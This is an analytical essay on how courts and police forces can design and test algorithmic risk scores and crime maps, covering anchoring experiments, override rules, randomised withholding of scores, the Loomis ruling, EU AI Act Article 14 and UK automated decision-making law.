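A court or police force that buys a decision aid has to decide how staff will use it long before researchers agree on how strongly it will influence officials' decisions. If the agency doesn't choose what appears on the screen, when it appears, and what an official must do to disagree with it, the vendor's programmers will.

The three views lead to different advice. People who think that first inputs steer even experts would show officials as few of these inputs as possible, hold each one back until the official has formed an opinion, and not expect training to make up for a badly designed screen. People who think it reasonable for officials to adjust their judgments toward a good tool's output would measure the tool's errors and tell users about them. They would also worry about officials ignoring good scores, not only about them following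 bad ones. People who think judges mostly go their own way would ask whether the tool is worth buying. They might suggest that a legislature that wants different decisions attach a recommendation to the score, as Kentucky did.

On any of these views, however, an agency needs to know how accurate the tool is on local cases, because otherwise nobody can tell whether officials' decisions improve when they move toward its output. The agency also needs a record of what officials would have decided without the tool. None of the evidence for these views supports buying a tool and trusting the person who uses it to catch its mistakes.

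### Whether and when to show the output

The case for hiding a score is strongest when the official isn't allowed to use it. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing, held that a COMPAS score may inform the conditions of supervision but not the severity of the sentence. But the judge receives the score in the presentence report, before making either decision. A clerk could hold back those pages until the judge had written down the length of the sentence. This would take almost no work, and the judge wouldn't have to disregard a number already read, which judges find hard.

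Where officials may use the score, the usual advice is to ask for their own estimate first. The evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. In one experiment, laypeople who answered first ended up closer to the score and gained little or no accuracy. The better reason to ask first is that it leaves a record of the official's unaided opinion.

A program could also show the score only when it differs from the official's estimate by, say, 20 points or more. Officials would then see fewer scores, and only those that might change a decision. But they would soon learn that a blank screen means the score is close to their estimate, much as Virginia's judges learned to read an empty box. None of the experiments on risk scores tested this design.

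### A number, a range or a category

British police tools present their results in different ways. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022) describes one in Avon and Somerset that scores offenders from 0 to 100, one in West Yorkshire that displays low, medium or high, and a London database of suspected gang members that uses red, amber and green. Kent's tool for minor assaults and public order offences recommends whether to investigate further, close the case pending further evidence, or send it to a supervisor.

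Categories are quick to read but hide differences. If a tool cuts its 100-point scale at 33 and 67, people with scores of 34 and 66 get the same label, while people with scores of 66 and 68 get different ones. A number avoids this but can look more precise than it is. It can also merge things that an officer needs to know separately. The Avon and Somerset score combines the likelihood of an offence with the harm it would cause, so a 50 could mean a likely theft or an unlikely stabbing. Showing the two parts separately would help whichever view of anchoring is right.

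A decision aid's output seems to influence people more when it has the same form as the answer they have to give. So an agency that wants officials to weigh a score for themselves should probably show a probability without a recommendation.

A range such as "20% to 40%" shows how uncertain the tool is, which officials need to know to weigh its estimate sensibly. But a cautious official might look only at the 40%. None of the experiments on risk scores compared a range with a single figure, so the advice to show ranges is only a reasonable guess.

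### Several maps, and who sets the default

Showing several crime maps side by side would help officers see which hotspots depend on the settings. Suppose a program maps the same burglaries at each of the four bandwidths that Haque and colleagues offered in Milwaukee. A hotspot that appears on all four maps is probably a large cluster, while one that appears only at the smallest bandwidth may be a few burglaries on one street. But all four maps would use the same crime reports, so their agreement would not be evidence about unreported crime, and an officer could easily mistake it for four separate confirmations. No study described here randomly assigned officers to see either one map or several.

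Testing the map settings on later crimes beforehand can help an agency decide which ones to show officers. The agency could map the burglaries from January to June under each setting, shade the densest 5% of the city on each map, and count how many of July's burglaries fall inside the shading. If the default map's shading contains 30 out of 100 and another's contains 29, the choice between them is arbitrary, and officers should know that. If the other contains only 15, there is little reason to show it. The test still favours places where people report crime, and it should cover more than one month.

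A named person at the agency should be responsible for the default, record the reason for it and repeat the test. A vendor may have chosen the default for another city, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court warned that risk tools need regular adjustment as populations change. Letting each officer choose a default would be worse, because two shifts could then plan patrols from different maps without knowing it. The interviews with crime analysts support making one person responsible, since some analysts kept defaults they didn't understand. No one has tested whether a better default would change where officers go.

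### What an override should require

Many agencies ask for a reason only when an official departs from the tool. This makes it easier to agree with the tool, which is useful if the tool is good and officials override it badly, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. If the tool is poor, the same rule makes officials less likely to correct its errors. An agency that doesn't yet know whether its tool is good should ask for a short reason whether or not the official follows it, or ask for reasons in a random sample of cases.

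A form that asks for a "reason for override" encourages stock phrases such as "flight risk". Asking which fact the tool leaves out would direct officials to the one thing they can add, and might stop them from counting a criminal record twice. This advice fits what distinguished the more successful bail judges, but it hasn't been tested separately.

Setting a target for how often staff override a decision aid is a bad idea. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes a prediction by the state's corrections department that staff will disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases. It also quotes the COMPAS developer's guide, which recommends encouraging staff to override the score when appropriate. The 10% figure is a helpful reminder that the tool will sometimes be wrong, but using it as a quota would push staff to invent disagreements if the tool is good, or to stop overriding it after one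 case in ten if it is bad.

### A test before adoption

Before deploying a tool, an agency can measure how strongly it anchors the officials who will use it. The agency removes the names from closed cases and asks those officials to judge them again. In each case, the software randomly shows the tool's score lowered by 10 points, shows it raised by 10 points, or hides it. If officials estimate the risk at 36% on average with the lowered scores and 44% with the raised ones, the anchoring index is the 8-point difference in estimates divided by the 20-point difference in scores, or 0.4. For a map, the test would vary the starting bandwidth and measure how far the planned patrols move. The answers don't affect anyone's liberty, and the agency can tell the participants afterwards which scores it altered.

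An index of 0.4 may be too high or too low. To find out, the agency can take the estimates that officials made with the score hidden, average each one with the tool's real score using different weights, and check which weights best predict what happened. A best weight of 0.6 for the score would mean that officials use the tool too little, and 0.2 would mean that they use it too much. The method accounts for facts that officials and the tool share. Its main weakness is that the agency knows how people behaved only if a judge released them.

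The number of participants depends on how small an effect the agency wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. This gives 47 per group for d = 0.58, the average for legal studies with a control group, and 174 for d = 0.3. The average corrected for publication bias, 0.40, requires 98. Planning for the smaller effects is safer, especially if the agency hopes to show that its tool is harmless. With 47 people per group, a measured effect of 0.2 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.6, so a reassuring result could hide an effect as large as the legal average.

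These figures assume one judgement per person. If each person judges 12 cases, and any two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, detecting an effect of 0.3 takes

$$174 \times \frac{1 + 11 \times 0.3}{12} \approx 62$$

people per group. It takes far fewer if everyone sees six raised and six lowered scores, because differences between harsh and lenient people then cancel out. About 21 people in total would be enough, which even a modest police force could manage. That figure assumes that everyone responds to the score about equally, and the real number would be higher if some officers follow it and others ignore it.

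A test with paper cases can reveal a bad screen design before the agency has trained everybody to use it, but it can't show how officers will behave after a year with the tool.

### Monitoring after adoption

Zilka and colleagues call on agencies to document how they will monitor a tool in use. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it can't reveal anchoring. Suppose that judges in two courts override the same tool in 10% of cases. In one court, they would have disagreed with it in 10% of cases even without seeing its recommendations, so it may not have changed any decisions. In the other, they would have disagreed in 30%, so it changed at least a fifth of all decisions.

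To tell the courts apart, an agency has to know what its officials decide without the score. It can find out by having the software withhold the score in a random share of real cases while still recording it in the background:

$$\text{shift toward the tool} = \text{disagreement when hidden} - \text{disagreement when shown}$$

The Dane County trial hid the score in half of the cases. With that split, a trial would need about 2,500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disagreement from 30% to 25%. If the agency withholds the score in only a tenth of cases, it would need about 7,200. A busy bail court could reach that number and then continue the trial to see whether the tool's influence grows or fades.

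Randomly withholding the score also lets an agency compare what happens to defendants with and without it. The method in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* includes a check on whether a score makes decisions fairer. In Dane County, this check showed that the score had little effect on racial differences and affected women and men differently, neither of which would have shown up in a count of overrides.

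Defence lawyers may object that withholding scores at random deprives some clients of a score that would have helped them. The objection is serious if the agency already knows that the score improves decisions. If it doesn't know, there is no established benefit to lose, and a court can agree in advance to stop the test once the answer is clear. A more practical difficulty is that officials learn the tool's scoring patterns from the cases in which they see its scores. Withholding the score from whole courtrooms for a few months would reduce this problem but require more cases.

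### What Wisconsin requires

The law in most places doesn't demand this kind of evidence. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His COMPAS report rated him high-risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, and judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The first limit is not easy to follow, because the court also allows judges to use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison,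 which is a decision about incarceration.

Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and five cautions. The first is that the developer keeps secret how the factors are weighted. The scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and at the time nobody had validated it for Wisconsin. Finally, the developer intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

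All five cautions concern the tool, and none covers the risk that a score may shift a judge's own estimate. In an experiment, the warnings did not change people's bail decisions. The duty to give independent reasons comes closer to addressing this risk, but a judge can give good reasons for a prison term that is six months longer because of the score.

In Loomis's case, the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge was presumably sincere, but so, presumably, were the German lawyers who were influenced by a dice throw they called irrelevant. The judge also said that the score reinforced what Loomis's history suggested. But according to the ruling, COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, so the judge was partly counting the same history twice. A provisional sentence, written before the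 judge saw the report, would have been much better evidence of whether the score affected the sentence than the judge's later statement.

Chief Justice Roggensack added in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, using "rely" to mean "depend". A judge who weighs the score alongside everything else can comply with that rule too, yet still be anchored by the score and give it slightly too much weight without noticing.

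### What Europe and Britain require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming the problem. Article 14 (reproduced by activeMind.legal) requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The Act's term for this tendency is automation bias, and it specifically mentions systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.

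Most agencies don't have to comply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, applies the rules to the group of high-risk uses that includes policing and justice from 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also softened a training duty that already applies. Agencies that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

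Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. That is a modest goal, given how little warnings have done to reduce anchoring. The duty also falls on the company that supplies the system, although the police force or court often decides whether officials see the score before or after they form an opinion. And automation bias, which is over-reliance on a system's output, isn't quite the same as anchoring. An officer who sees a score of 70%, thinks it far too high and writes down 50% has not deferred to the system, but she has still been anchored if she would have written 30% without seeing the score.

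Britain's rule for police depends on whether a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act whose current wording came fully into force in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that people affected by significant decisions of that kind have the right to receive information, challenge the decision and ask for human intervention, with exceptions for purposes such as national security.

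Few police tools fall under these safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, notes in *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* that police rarely make harmful decisions by machine alone. If an officer reads a risk score and then decides, the main question is whether the officer had a real part in the decision. In *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, the ICO says a person's involvement must be active and more than a rubber stamp. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the regulator's draft guidance adds that reviewers need suitable training, must act before the decision takes effect, and must do more than occasional spot checks.

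The British test's conditions are sensible and would exclude an officer who routinely clicks "accept". But a well-trained officer who reads the whole file can still be anchored, and the test doesn't measure that. It covers whether a person was properly involved, while Article 14 concerns whether that person can stay aware of a bias, and *Loomis* concerns whether the judge had other reasons. An agency could satisfy all three without knowing how much its tool influences decisions.

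### Why a token review is tempting

The public may not press agencies to check how well human review works. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal.

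In a talk on the project, Hermstrüwer (2026) explained that the researchers randomly assigned each participant to assess a robot court, a human court or a mixed one, and described the human judge's review as either thorough or brief. A brief review was enough to close the gap. However, participants were assessing a written description of a procedure, and people who learn that a relative was jailed after a two-minute review might feel differently.

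Chen and colleagues found that human review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. An agency that looked only at average approval would miss this difference.

An agency short of staff has obvious reasons to prefer a token review. If a court handles 10,000 bail cases a year, and a thorough review takes 20 minutes while a brief one takes two, brief reviews would save 3,000 hours of judges' time a year. If these experiments are a guide, most people will consider the procedure just as fair. The agency can also name a human who made each decision, and that person can take the blame for mistakes that began with the tool.

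Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing": nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Anchoring makes it harder to detect because it can affect even diligent, honest reviewers. A judge who sees the recommendation first and has two minutes to check it will usually find something in the file that supports it, and may sincerely believe the decision was her own. Neither she nor the public can know what she would have decided without it. If the court withheld the recommendation in randomly chosen cases and published the results, outsiders could check how much it influenced judges. If judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 97% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they didn't, the court would have to explain what its human review was adding.
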